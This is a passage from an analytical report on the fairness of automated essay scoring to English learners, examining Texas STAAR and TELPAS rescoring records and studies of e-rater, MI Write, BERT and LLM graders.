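Districts and parents can ask for a human to rescore a written answer. Requests on reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, Menchaca reports. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores, 58 percent of which had come from the machine.

These figures can't give an error rate, because districts choose which tests to submit. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, a district pays $50 when a request does not improve the score, so it has good reason to send only promising cases. The success rate fell as districts sent more cases, probably because they had started with their strongest ones. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that scores had changed on 28 percent of the tests submitted in 2025 by late July, when some reviews were still under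 way. In 2026 the rate was about 21 percent.

The review also records errors in only one direction, because the state never lowers a score. Ordinary disagreement between machine and human scores is enough to produce many increases. In the 2024 random check, the two scores for ideas differed on 46 percent of essays, though their means were nearly equal. If a district had submitted essays at random, a human rater would have given roughly 23 percent a higher score for ideas and about as many a lower one, but the state would have recorded only the increases.

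The 58 percent figure is also a poor measure of the machine's accuracy. The machine gives about three quarters of all scores, so human scores were more likely than machine scores to rise on review. This does not show that people score less accurately, because the program sends them the hardest responses.

The third-grade results from 2025 are hard to explain by selection alone. About 70 percent of the third-grade tests submitted for rescoring statewide received higher scores, far above the rate for all grades under the same rules. Dallas submitted roughly 450 third-grade tests, of which 85 percent rose, nearly 40 percent by 4 points or more on the 10-point scale. Two careful readers seldom differ by that much. A mistaken automatic zero or a fault in the scoring models for that year's essay could produce such a jump, but the published figures do not show the cause. Human scores for a random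 sample of third-grade essays would show how common the problem was.

The Dallas Morning News describes a Dallas high school where 22 of the 59 tests submitted for rescoring received higher scores. Seven students went from failing to passing, and some of them no longer needed remedial English. The principal doubted that parents at the school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 of their own money. Whether a student gets a correction therefore depends heavily on the district. The published record does not show how many requests or corrections involved emergent bilingual students.

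The agency argues that changed scores reflect the difficulty of judging writing, whether a person or a machine does it. It also notes that changes are rare, with about 6,200 by July 2025 out of more than 3 million reading tests. That share is too low to serve as an error rate because nobody rechecked most of the other tests. Officials say the program is not generative AI and does not learn from one response to the next, which is consistent with retraining it once after the exam.

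In July 2025 a Texas appeals court ruled against a group of districts that had challenged the exam and its scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring shows whether machine and human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on testing and testified for the state, attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement. The court's point about rescoring is sound, but it also means that the rescoring record can't establish that the machine's scores were right.

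Since December 2025, human scorers have automatically rescored essays when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that state law will require automatic rescoring by hand for certain reading tests from 2027–28. Districts do not choose which essays are rescored this way, so comparing the old and new scores by student group would avoid the main weakness of the request figures, though it would cover only students just below a cutoff.

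Another proposal, Hinojosa's *H.B. No. 5282* for the 2025 legislative session, sought to ban machine scoring unless the training data included responses from emergent bilingual students (English learners) and an independent body certified that there was no measurable bias against them. Taken literally, that standard is almost impossible to meet, because with some 10,000 emergent bilingual responses per question, the state could measure a difference far too small to affect anyone's result.

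*After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that about 27,200 students gained credit in a separate correction in September 2026. That correction involved brief typed answers, such as a single word or number, which the scoring program does not score.

### The dispute over TELPAS

Texas also uses machine scoring on the Texas English Language Proficiency Assessment System (TELPAS), a test of listening, reading, writing and speaking that only English learners take. About a million students take it each year. Before 2018, teachers rated their own students' speaking. Since then, students have recorded their answers at a computer, and a program has scored most of the recordings. Texas added machine scoring of writing in 2023.

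The Texas Tribune found that about half of students in grades 4 to 12 earned the top speaking score in each of the four years before the redesign, but only about 10 percent have done so since. The agency replied that such shifts are common when a standardized test replaces local judgments, and that speaking and writing are harder than listening and reading. Teachers may well have been generous to students they knew. Because the test, the setting and the scorer all changed at once, the drop alone cannot show how much the scoring program contributed. To measure that, human raters would need to score a random sample of the same recordings without seeing the program's scores.

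Rescoring results support the program's critics somewhat more on the TELPAS speaking test than on STAAR. The state raised 9 percent of the speaking tests it reviewed in 2023, down from 13 percent in 2022, and the machine had originally scored more than 95 percent of those that rose. People scored 17 to 23 percent of all TELPAS speaking and writing tests in those years. If the reviewed speaking tests had a similar mix, machine scores were at least four times as likely to rise as human scores, whereas on STAAR human scores were more likely to rise. Schools chose which tests to challenge, although many did so without hearing the recordings. In the Spring Branch district, which sent more than 800 speaking tests for review in 2022, over a third of the scores rose.

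Edith Treviño, a former specialist at a state education service center, worries that the program penalizes fluent students who have an accent or mix in words from their first language. To test this, the agency would need to compare machine and human scores by first language, as researchers have done for TOEFL. The agency's 2024 study refers to a separate report on TELPAS scoring, but the *Technical Digest* does not list one.

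A low TELPAS score can keep a student in English-support classes and out of electives or advanced courses, though the test is not a graduation requirement. To pass, students must earn the top rating in at least three of the four TELPAS skills. If the program scores fluent speakers too low, some will remain classified as emergent bilingual and raise that group's average on the STAAR reading exam. This would make the gap between emergent bilingual students and their classmates look smaller, even though neither the students' English nor the scoring of their essays had changed.

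## Checks against measures other than the human score

The group results from Texas compare the machine with human raters, so they would look just as good if the raters were unfair to English learners and the machine had copied them. Johnson and colleagues' methods remove only random error from human scores, so any harshness the raters share would remain. To detect this shared harshness, an auditor needs a measure of ability that does not come from those raters.

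Scoring models pick up human raters' habits, including the tendency to give longer essays higher scores. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* reports that a model using only word count and its square explained 53 percent of the variation in one set of human ratings. Some of this is legitimate, since a longer essay has more room to develop an argument. But on essays from NAEP, a national assessment in the United States, e-rater models gave length even more weight than human raters did. Two other studies found that experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' scores did. A learner who needs longer to find the right words, and so writes less in the time allowed, could lose points from both the human and the machine, and comparing their scores would reveal only the machine's extra deduction.

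Human raters are not necessarily unfair to second-language writers. The TOEFL study by Lee, Breland and Muraki found no important difference between East Asian and European writers. But all of them wrote English as a second language, so the study doesn't show how raters treat second-language writers compared with native speakers.

### Predicting a second measure

The usual design takes a second measure of the same students, such as a state exam, and predicts it from the essay score with a regression:

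outside score = a + b × essay score + c × learner + d × learner × essay score

Here "learner" is 1 for English learners and 0 for other students, and the essay score is measured from its average. The coefficient c shows how much better or worse learners do on the outside measure than other students when both have the average essay score. The coefficient d shows whether an extra essay point goes with the same change in the outside measure for learners as for others. The analyst fits the regression once with human scores and once with machine scores.

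Suppose that one essay point corresponds to 50 points on the outside measure, that human scores are exactly right, and that the machine's only error is to deduct 0.3 points from every learner. Learners then do 15 points better on the outside measure than their machine scores predict, so c is 15. But d stays at zero, and the correlation between machine scores and outside scores among learners does not change, because every learner loses the same amount. A study that reports only this correlation would miss the penalty.

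Now suppose the outside test unfairly gives learners 20 points too few. Then c falls to −5 for the machine and −20 for the human raters. The difference is still 15, the machine's extra deduction, but either value alone would make the essay scores look too generous to learners. A biased outside measure can therefore show whether the machine is harsher than the raters, but not whether either is fair.

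### Machine and human scores in grades 3 to 5

Wilson and Huang used this kind of design in *Validity of automated essay scores for elementary-age English language learners* (2024). They studied MI Write, a classroom program that scores students' writing and gives feedback. It runs on Project Essay Grade, the scoring engine that Huang and Wilson later compared with three language models. *Middle school teachers’ implementation and perceptions of automated writing evaluation* explains that the developers built scoring models for three genres and five grade bands rather than for single topics, so teachers can set their own questions. The developers still aimed for scores consistent with human ratings.

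Wilson and Huang examined how well machine scores from MI Write and human scores of essays predicted results on two tests, a writing test for English learners and a state writing test for the general population. The sample was 2,829 students in grades 3 to 5, including English learners and others. Among English learners, the machine score predicted both tests about as well as the human score did. But both scores were less closely related to state test results among English learners than among other students. Wilson and Huang conclude that MI Write reproduced the biases of human scoring and was not uniquely biased.

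The results support the claim that MI Write tracked learners' ability about as well as human raters did, although similar predictive strength does not rule out that the machine took the same amount off every learner's score. The results do not establish the further claim that it reproduced human bias. The link to the state test would be weaker if both scorers were poor at telling learners' strong essays from their weak ones, which would be a real fault in the scoring. But it would also be weaker if the state test measured learners' writing badly or if learners' scores varied less.

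### Why essay scores predict less for English learners

Zhang and Wilson (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Automated Writing Evaluation*, found the same weaker link among older students. They used data on 3,307 students in grades 6 to 8 in one American school district, of whom 466 were English learners. Students wrote argumentative essays for MI Write in fall, winter and spring, and took the Smarter Balanced state English test in spring. Depending on grade and season, the correlation between essay and test scores was 0.30 to 0.45 for English learners and 0.51 to 0.66 for other students. The study had no human essay scores, so it cannot show whether human raters' scores would have tracked the test more closely.

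The way schools define the group could produce much of this difference. Students lose the English learner label once they show enough English, so one who writes strong essays and still has the label is likely to be weak in something else, such as reading, and to do worse on the state test than the essays suggest. This flattens the line that predicts test scores from essay scores, even if the machine scores every essay correctly. A line that predicts essay scores from test scores is affected much less, because the missing students are mainly those with high test scores, and leaving them out shortens the line without changing its slope much.

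The table gives both slopes, calculated from the spring correlations and the spread of the scores. MI Write scores run from 6 to 30 and state test scores from 2,000 to 3,000.

| Grade | Test points per essay point, learners | Test points per essay point, others | Essay points per 100 test points, learners | Essay points per 100 test points, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 | 11.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
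| 7 | 8.5 | 14.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 7.8 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

When essay scores are used to predict test scores, the slope for English learners is 30 to 49 percent lower than for other students. When test scores are used to predict essay scores, it is only 7 to 25 percent lower. The weaker relationship for English learners is therefore probably due more to how students are classified than to how MI Write scores their essays. The calculation is rough, because schools do not classify students from this test alone and each grade had only about 150 English learners. Some of the remaining difference may come from a weakness in the essay scores. Zhang and Wilson cite a study of grades 3 to 5 that found scores were less reliable for struggling writers than for other students.

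Learners also did worse on the state test than other students with the same machine score. In grade 6, they averaged 13.5 on the spring essay and 2,409 on the test, while other students averaged 17.3 and 2,520. The trend line for other students predicts a test score of about 2,475 for an essay average of 13.5, so learners fell 65 points short. The shortfall was 56 points in grade 7 and 77 in grade 8, or between half and three quarters of a standard deviation. If MI Write had scored learners unfairly low, they would have tended to do better on the test than other students with the same machine score.

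Random error in the essay scores flattens the prediction line, which accounts for part of the shortfall. In grade 6, other students' spring essay scores correlated at 0.77 with their fall scores. If that is the reliability of one essay score, correcting for it reduces the shortfall from 65 points to about 52. The correction should probably be larger, because Zhang and Wilson filled in missing essay scores from the student's other essays, which inflates the correlation. Reading probably explains much of the rest, since the state test covers reading and the essay tasks deliberately had no source texts. A gap in reading could also hide a penalty in the essay scores, so the shortfall does not prove that MI Write treats learners fairly.

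Zhang and Wilson mainly wanted to know whether schools could use MI Write to find students at risk of falling below proficiency on the state test. They measured its accuracy as the chance that a student who fell short had a lower essay score than a student who passed, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In spring this was 0.70 for learners and 0.79 for other students. But only about 28 of the 466 learners passed, so their estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 0.80, which includes the other students' 0.79. The learners' interval for fall also included the other students' value, and their interval for winter ended just below it.

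Zhang and Wilson set separate machine-score cutoffs for learners and other students, balancing at-risk students missed against students wrongly flagged. Only 12 percent of learners above their spring cutoff passed the state test, compared with 72 percent of other students above theirs. A school that relied on the machine score would wrongly assume that most of these learners were on track and might not offer them help. Zhang and Wilson recommend human-scored writing tests for learners whom the machine flags as at risk. But 97 percent of flagged learners did not pass, so a second check would be more useful for those the machine did not flag.

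### e-rater and writing outside the test

For a university, the best outside measure may be the writing students do in their courses. ETS's *Validity Evidence Supporting the Interpretation and Use of TOEFL iBT Scores* lists course placements, grades and students' assessments of their own English among the measures researchers have compared with TOEFL scores. Enright and Quinlan (2010), in *Complementing Human Judgment of Essays Written by English Language Learners*, include other measures of writing ability in their case for using e-rater alongside a human rater.

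Weigle (2011) tested e-rater this way on TOEFL's independent essay, in which students argued for an opinion from their own knowledge and experience. The study compared e-rater and human scores with students' ratings of their own writing, their instructors' ratings, and independent ratings of their writing from outside the test. Both kinds of score correlated moderately with these measures, and the correlations differed little between e-rater and human scores. E-rater was also more consistent across topics than individual human raters were, although some of the features behind its scores varied with the topic.

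These results support using e-rater for TOEFL writers in general, but an overall correlation is a poor test of fairness between language groups. Suppose a fifth of the writers come from China and e-rater scores them 0.25 standard deviations too high, the excess that ETS found relative to human raters. This adds about 0.01 to the variance of the scores (0.25² × 0.2 × 0.8) and lowers a correlation of 0.40 to about 0.398, a drop too small to notice. To detect the error, an auditor would have to check whether Chinese writers do worse on the outside measure than other writers with the same e-rater score.

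Coursework would be especially useful for checking whether memorized passages explain these students' high e-rater scores. If they do, the passages should help much less in an assignment on an unfamiliar subject, and the students' coursework would be worse than their e-rater scores predict. Instructors' ratings are still human judgments, however, and instructors and exam raters may both dislike foreign-sounding phrases. Students' self-ratings avoid this problem but depend on how modest or confident the students are.

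Weigle's findings also concern TOEFL's independent essay, which ETS replaced in 2023 with a contribution to an academic discussion. ETS reports that 242 test-takers wrote similarly on both tasks, based on measures such as grammatical accuracy and variety of vocabulary. This makes the findings more likely to apply to the new task, but a scoring model may not predict coursework equally well from both.

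Developers can also use another measure in training. *Use of e-rater in Scoring of the TOEFL iBT Writing Test* discusses training e-rater to predict the scores that raters would give the same person's essays on a parallel version of the test. A lucky topic or an unusually generous rater would then affect the model less. But the target is still human scores, so a prejudice that raters apply to every essay by the same writer would remain.

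### Bias in the outside measure

The parts of a state test may not be equally fair to all groups. Matta, Mercer and Keller-Margulis (2023) examined automated writing scores by race and ethnicity and found no evidence that the scores were biased. Yet among students with the same automated score in grade 4, overall state test results three years later differed by group, while results on the test's essay did not. The researchers suspect that the multiple-choice sections on revising and editing introduced differences unrelated to writing ability. An analyst who had only the overall results might have concluded that the automated scores were biased.

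The risk is greatest for English learners when the outside measure is another English test. If difficult wording in the questions prevents learners from showing how well they can write, both their essay scores and their test scores may be too low. The regression could then show no difference between learners and other students, even though both scores underestimate the learners. Smarter Balanced is also a weaker check on MI Write because a machine may score some of its writing tasks too. If the two machines make similar mistakes with learners' essays, those mistakes will account for part of the agreement between the two sets of scores.

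Using a test of another subject may not solve the problem. *Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that a language screener can misrepresent how well young children learning two languages perform in mathematics. Exam bodies would do better to use several outside measures with different weaknesses. If learners outperform their machine scores both in later course grades and on a test in their first language, a penalty in the essay scores becomes a much more likely explanation than a flaw in either outside measure.

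## Experiments that alter the training data or the wording

Comparing existing scores can show that a machine treats two groups differently, but it seldom shows why. Experiments get closer to the cause by changing one thing, such as whose answers train the model or how an essay is worded, keeping everything else the same, and scoring again.

### Training on English learners, other students or both

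Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, tested whether a model scores English learners worse when its training data includes few of their answers. They used written answers to 21 questions from the eighth-grade California Science Test. Human raters score each answer 0, 1 or 2. About 15 percent of the students were English learners. The researchers grouped students no longer classified as English learners with the other students.

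For each question, the researchers trained the language model BERT four times: on learners' answers only, on other students' answers only, on a mixture in the natural proportions, and on an equal mixture. All four training sets were the same size, so the number of learner answers limited their size. Each question had roughly 30,000, 1,000 or 200 learner answers, and the table gives medians across the questions in each of these three groups. Accuracy is exact agreement with the human score, and the gap is the difference in scores between other students and learners.

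| Training answers | Accuracy, 30,000 | Gap, 30,000 | Accuracy, 1,000 | Gap, 1,000 | Accuracy, 200 | Gap, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | | 0.54 | | 0.33 | | 0.49 |
| Natural mixture | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Equal mixture | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| English learners only | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Other students only | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

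With the two larger training sets, neither accuracy nor the score gap differed significantly, and Guo and colleagues concluded that there is no bias when the training set is large enough. With 200 learner responses, the learner-only model performed poorly. Its median accuracy fell to 0.54 and its median score gap to 0.14, compared with a gap of 0.49 for the human raters.

The gap probably narrowed because this model gave very few top scores to anyone, rather than because it scored more fairly. *BRIDGE the Gap*, by an overlapping team using the same exam, reports that about 60 percent of questions of this size have ten or fewer learner answers with a score of 2. A model trained only on learners' answers therefore has hardly any examples of a top answer. If it then gives nearly everyone a 0 or a 1, other students lose more than learners do, because more of them had earned a 2. The gap was exactly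 zero on at least one question, as it would be if the model gave every answer the same score. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether a narrower gap meant less bias against learners or lower scores for everyone else.

The equal mixture also narrowed the gap, to 0.37. Guo and colleagues recommend training on essays by learners and other students in their natural proportions, because that mixture came closest to the gap in human scores. This recommendation depends on that gap being right.

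*Fairness in Automated Essay Scoring* (Schaller et al., 2024) reports a similar loss of accuracy on German school essays. Models trained only on essays by students of higher cognitive ability, or only on essays by students of lower ability, gave scores that showed no bias but were very inaccurate for students unlike those in the training set.

### What the "no bias" finding rests on

Guo and colleagues measured accuracy on a set of answers of which learners wrote about 15 percent, so a model that was 10 percentage points less accurate on learners' answers would lose only 1.5 points of overall accuracy. Their test for bias also compared the four models with one another, so it would have found nothing if all four were equally accurate overall and equally poor at scoring learners.

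The score gaps are more informative, because they do compare learners with other students. But the researchers had very few questions in each size. They used a signed-rank test, which checks whether the machine's gap differs from the human gap in the same direction on most questions, giving more weight to large differences. If nothing but chance were at work, the machine's gap would be as likely to be wider as narrower on each question. The chance that all five questions in the middle size go the same way is then

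2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

Researchers usually call a result significant only when this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05. With five questions, no result could have been significant, even if a model had doubled the gap on all five. The lowest possible p-value is 0.031 with six questions and 0.002 with ten.

The paper's abstract and methods section give different numbers of questions for the largest and smallest dataset sizes. The abstract lists ten questions with about 30,000 learner responses, five with 1,000 and six with 200, while the methods section lists six, five and ten. The p-values fit the methods section. For the learner-only model at the smallest size, the paper reports p = 0.002, which is impossible with six questions and is the minimum possible with ten. This minimum also means that the model narrowed the gap on all ten questions.

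The evidence for "no bias" with 30,000 learner responses comes from six questions, and the evidence with 1,000 comes from a test that could not have detected bias. The size of the differences is more reassuring than the tests. With 30,000 learner responses, the natural mixture's median gap was within 0.004 points of the human median gap.

### A wider gap in top scores

*BRIDGE the Gap* looked for bias at the top of the scale. On the median question, only 3.76 percent of learners' answers earned a 2, and these made up less than 1 percent of all answers. The researchers expected a model trained on so few examples to score learners' best answers too low.

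They chose five questions with about 200,000 responses each, which left plenty of top-scoring learner answers for testing. They trained on only 1 percent of the usual training set, or about 1,400 answers, roughly 200 of them by learners. Each of the five questions had between 713 and 3,658 top-scoring learner answers in all, so a training set would have contained about 5 to 26 of them.

The researchers measured *bias amplification*, the amount by which the machine widens the gap in top scores. They first took the share of each group that receives a 2 from the human raters, and the share that receives a 2 from the machine. Within a group, the two shares can differ for two reasons. The machine may raise some answers to a 2 that the raters scored lower (false positives, FP), and it may lower some that the raters gave a 2 (false negatives, FN). With both expressed as shares of all the group's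 answers,

machine's share − raters' share = FP − FN.

Bias amplification is the machine's gap between the groups minus the raters' gap, so it equals

(FP for others − FN for others) − (FP for learners − FN for learners),

which rearranges to

(FP for others − FP for learners) + (FN for learners − FN for others).

The measure is therefore positive when the machine gives other students more undeserved top scores, when it denies learners more deserved ones, or both. A positive value doesn't necessarily mean that the machine under-scores strong learners, though *BRIDGE the Gap* treats it as a sign of this. Suppose the raters give a 2 to 20 percent of other students and 4 percent of learners, a gap of 16 points. The machine misses one in ten of these answers in both groups, so a learner who deserves a 2 is as likely to get it as any other student who deserves one. These misses lower the share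 of 2s by 2 points for other students and 0.4 for learners. The machine also wrongly raises 3 percent of the other students' answers to a 2 and 0.5 percent of the learners', perhaps because more of the other students were close to a 2 already. The machine's shares are then 21 and 4.1 percent, the gap is 16.9 points, and bias amplification is 0.9 points.

With no added training data, bias amplification ranged from 0.73 to 1.56 percentage points and averaged 1.19, so the model widened the existing gaps by 3.4 to 9.0 percent. The amplification was significantly above zero on all five questions across ten training runs.

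The effect on learners depends on which errors produced the 1.19 points. If they all came from learners being denied top scores, then on a question where 4 percent of learners deserved one, nearly a third of those learners would not get it. If they all came from other students getting top scores they didn't deserve, no learner would lose a point, though learners would still look weaker by comparison. The results table gives only the total. A list of missed top scores for each group would show which errors were responsible, and the researchers must have had the data to make one.

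### How the two California findings fit together

Most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies disappears when their training sets are compared by size. BRIDGE used questions with very many answers, then discarded 99 percent of the training answers. Its models, trained on about 1,400 answers, most resemble the middle-sized group in Guo and colleagues' study, whose models were trained on at most slightly more than 1,000.

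At that middle size, the natural mixture's median gap was 0.345 points and the human gap was 0.329, a difference of 0.016. The p-value of 0.188 corresponds to four of the five questions going in the same direction, and the medians suggest that this direction was a wider gap. The BRIDGE models widened the mean score gap by almost the same amount, 0.014 points on average, with a range of 0.003 to 0.028. *BRIDGE the Gap* tested only the gap in top scores for significance, not the gap in means, and Guo and colleagues' test of the mean gap could not have reached significance with five questions.

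BRIDGE's figures also show that on most questions the gap widens at the top of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 2, a group's mean score equals the share of students with at least a 1 plus the share with a 2, so any widening of the gap in means can be split between those two shares. On four of the five questions, the wider gap in top scores accounts for all of the wider gap in means. On the first question, most of it came from the step between 0 and 1. BRIDGE was right to look at the top of the scale, whatever the mixture of errors there.

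Both findings can therefore be true. A model trained on tens of thousands of answers in the natural mixture nearly reproduces the gap in human scores. With about a thousand answers, it widens the gap slightly, mostly at the top score. The average increase of 0.014 points is equivalent to one learner in 70 losing a point relative to other students. This effect is small, but exam bodies often have training sets of roughly a thousand answers. Texas retrained its models for the 2024 grade 10 essay on about 1,760 essays, which are longer than science answers and depend more on language.

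### Synthetic answers as a remedy

Training on more top-scoring answers by English learners would be the obvious solution, but such answers are rare by definition. In a later article in the *Journal of Writing Research*, Zhang notes that collecting student writing is expensive and slow, and may be impractical for some exams. Several teams have therefore tried *data augmentation*, adding artificial examples to the training set.

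BRIDGE makes each synthetic answer from two real ones. GPT-4o writes a new answer that combines the scientific content of another student's top-scoring answer with the writing style of an English learner's answer. A separate model, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a real student wrote the result, and BRIDGE discards the answer if the estimate is 0.6 or lower. BRIDGE adds the remaining answers to the training set as learner answers with a score of 2.

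The researchers added 20 such answers per question. For comparison, they tried 20 additional real answers by top-scoring learners, copies of the few already in the training set, and GPT-4o paraphrases of those few. The table shows bias amplification in percentage points.

| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
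| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 1.19 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.67 |

BRIDGE cut the average by a little over 40 percent, while copies and paraphrases barely changed it or increased it. No method, including real answers, improved the results on question 4. The researchers report significant reductions on questions 1 and 5. Results varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.3 points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The discriminator mattered most on question 3, where many synthetic answers were poor and bias amplification stayed at 0.71 without it.

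On three questions, BRIDGE did better than real learner answers, which is surprising because it tries to imitate them. The researchers suggest that the synthetic answers give a more concentrated signal because they combine typical top-scoring content with learners' phrasing. Another possibility is that the model learned to associate the phrasing itself with a score of 2 and began to raise the scores of learners' weaker answers as well. Undeserved top scores reduce bias amplification just as much as deserved ones. Overall accuracy barely changed, but top-scoring learner answers are so rare that this would be expected under either explanation.

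The method also assumes that content and style can be separated. As evidence, the researchers show that a simple classifier can tell learners' answers from other students' answers with the same score. They infer that the answers differ in style, since equal scores should mean equal content. That inference is shaky on a three-point scale, where one answer scored 1 may barely have earned it while another nearly earned a 2. If learners' answers tend to be the weaker ones within each score, the classifier could be detecting differences in content. *BRIDGE the Gap* acknowledges that the separation may fail where language is part of what the test measures, and it does not try the method on essays.

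ETS tried synthetic essays in the study by Badola and colleagues, which reduced a scoring model's leniency toward every racial group but did not bring the groups closer together. The method used to produce the essays helps explain this result. The researchers gave GPT-4 or GPT-4o five essays with the same score, all by students of one racial or ethnic group, and asked it to guess the group and then write new essays in the same manner. Both models guessed correctly about a third of the time, somewhat more than the fifth expected by chance with five groups. GPT-4's guesses were strongly skewed toward "Asian" and GPT-4o's toward "White".

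For GPT-4o, essays based on wrong guesses gave higher agreement with human raters than essays based on correct ones (a QWK of 0.833 against 0.825) and a smaller overall SMD (0.03 against 0.06). If group-specific style were what helped, the correct guesses should have worked better. The comparison isn't clean, because there were more than twice as many essays based on wrong guesses, but something other than group style may well have been at work. Badola and colleagues had requested every score from 1 to 6 equally often, which gave the scoring model many more examples of rare scores. They did not test adding essays generated without any group in mind, which would have isolated the effect of group style. They also picked the best version of each scoring model using the same 2,000 essays on which they reported its results, 98 of them by Asian students. They call the study preliminary and say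 they do not know which properties of the essays made the difference.

A cheaper approach keeps the real essays but replaces most of the human scores with artificial ones. In *Cyborg Data*, North and Ormerod (2025) trained a large language model, Llama 3.1, on a tenth of the human-scored training essays in PERSUADE, used it to score the rest, and then trained smaller models on the combined set. The smallest, ELECTRA, reached a QWK of 0.809, compared with 0.658 when trained on the human-scored tenth alone and 0.813 when trained on human scores for every essay.

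An error in the large model's scores would pass to every model trained on them. North and Ormerod report that Llama scored English learners, among other groups, less favorably than the human raters had. Their table of means does not support this for learners. When people scored a tenth of the essays, the learners' mean in the combined set was 2.75, compared with 2.72 from human raters alone. Native speakers' mean fell from 3.40 to 3.33, so the gap between the groups narrowed. When people scored a fifth, both groups' means were 0.08 or 0.09 lower than the raters'. Llama gave fewer sixes than the raters, and this compression of the scale probably explains more of the differences than any particular harshness toward learners. Students would receive the smaller models' scores, which North and Ormerod do not report by group. For all students together, ModernBERT, the larger of these two models,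 became too lenient, with an SMD of 0.165.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

Experiments on wording don't require finding comparable students, because they compare versions of the same answer. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar and spelling errors, once in informal language and once with phrasing meant to sound non-native, such as "2x is becoming 8" in a mathematics answer. They prompted two open-weight models, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to score the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 10, judging only the content and not penalizing grammar, style or non-standard English.

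On essays, both models penalized all three changes anyway. The table shows the average number of points lost.

| Change to the essay | LLaMA 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The penalties also varied little from essay to essay. LLaMA's deductions for informal language had a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so nearly every essay lost between one and three points. In mathematics and programming, only one of twelve comparisons was significant, and one false positive in twelve would not be surprising. In that comparison, Qwen deducted 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics.

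Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the models are biased where judgment is subjective and largely fair where an answer is plainly right or wrong. This fits the small gaps in the California science results. But the mathematics answers were all good, and both models gave nearly all of them close to full marks. Partly correct answers would be a harder test, because the grader has to work out what the student meant.

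The essay penalties are also difficult to interpret, because an essay's content is harder to hold constant than an equation. Rewriting a careful argument in slang can blur a qualification or weaken a piece of evidence. The researchers assigned one human score to each question and did not have people score the altered versions separately, so part of the penalty may be deserved. They also did not run the models without the instruction to ignore style. The instruction clearly failed to remove the penalty, but it may have reduced it.

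Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, found much weaker effects with newer models. Their system scores a situational judgment test, which describes a difficult situation, such as two friends clashing over a group project, and asks what should be done. GPT-5 models detect specified behaviors in the answer, such as a proposal for settling the conflict. A regression trained on human ratings combines these into a score from 1 to 5, which is not supposed to depend on the quality of the English.

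The researchers altered 545 real answers and scored them again. Randomly changing up to 30 percent of the characters hardly affected the mean score, which was 3.11 for the originals and stayed between 2.98 and 3.21. At 40 percent, where the text is close to gibberish, the mean fell to 2.24. Rewriting the answers in simpler English also had little effect. One answer kept its score of 4.6 after its reading level dropped from grade 11.7 to grade 2.5.

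Walsh and Ivan conclude that writing quality generally does not affect the system's scores. The average score did rise slightly, from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex, but the simplest versions were also shorter, at 42 words against 54, and may have lost some content. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the mean to 3.28, so memorized phrases can still earn a little undeserved credit.

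This study differs from Jadhav and colleagues' in three ways: the models are newer, the system looks for specified behaviors instead of giving one overall judgment, and human ratings determine how much each behavior counts. Nobody has varied these one at a time. An exam body that wants the content of an answer to count has some reason to prefer this study's design, but both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which administers the test, so an independent check would carry more weight.

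### Changing only the description of the student

An even simpler experiment keeps the text the same and changes what the model is told about its writer. In the best-known early example, Warr, Oster and Isaac (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical student passages with different descriptions of the student's race, family income and school. Stating the student's race raised scores overall compared with not stating it, but the scores for "Black" and "White" students did not differ significantly. Differences appeared when the description only hinted at race. *BAIS* (Mishra, 2023), a blog post about the preprint, reports substantial gaps between students described as low-income or attending public schools and affluent students at elite private schools.

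Warr and colleagues interpret this as implicit racial bias. Income and school type are related to race in the United States, but a model that favored wealthy students regardless of race could produce the same result. The bias was stronger when the descriptions changed within a single chat, where the model could compare each student with earlier ones. Scoring each essay in a new session is a simple precaution against such comparisons.

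ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, but newer models are also sensitive to labels, in a different form. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) attached labels to identical essays, including race, motivation and English learner status, and examined the written feedback but did not measure scores. The Hechinger Report describes more praise and less criticism for some groups. According to Particle.news' *Stanford Study Finds AI Writing Feedback Shifts With Student Demographic Labels*, essays labeled as the work of English learners or Hispanic students drew more grammar correction, and those labeled as the work of White students drew more criticism of argument and evidence.

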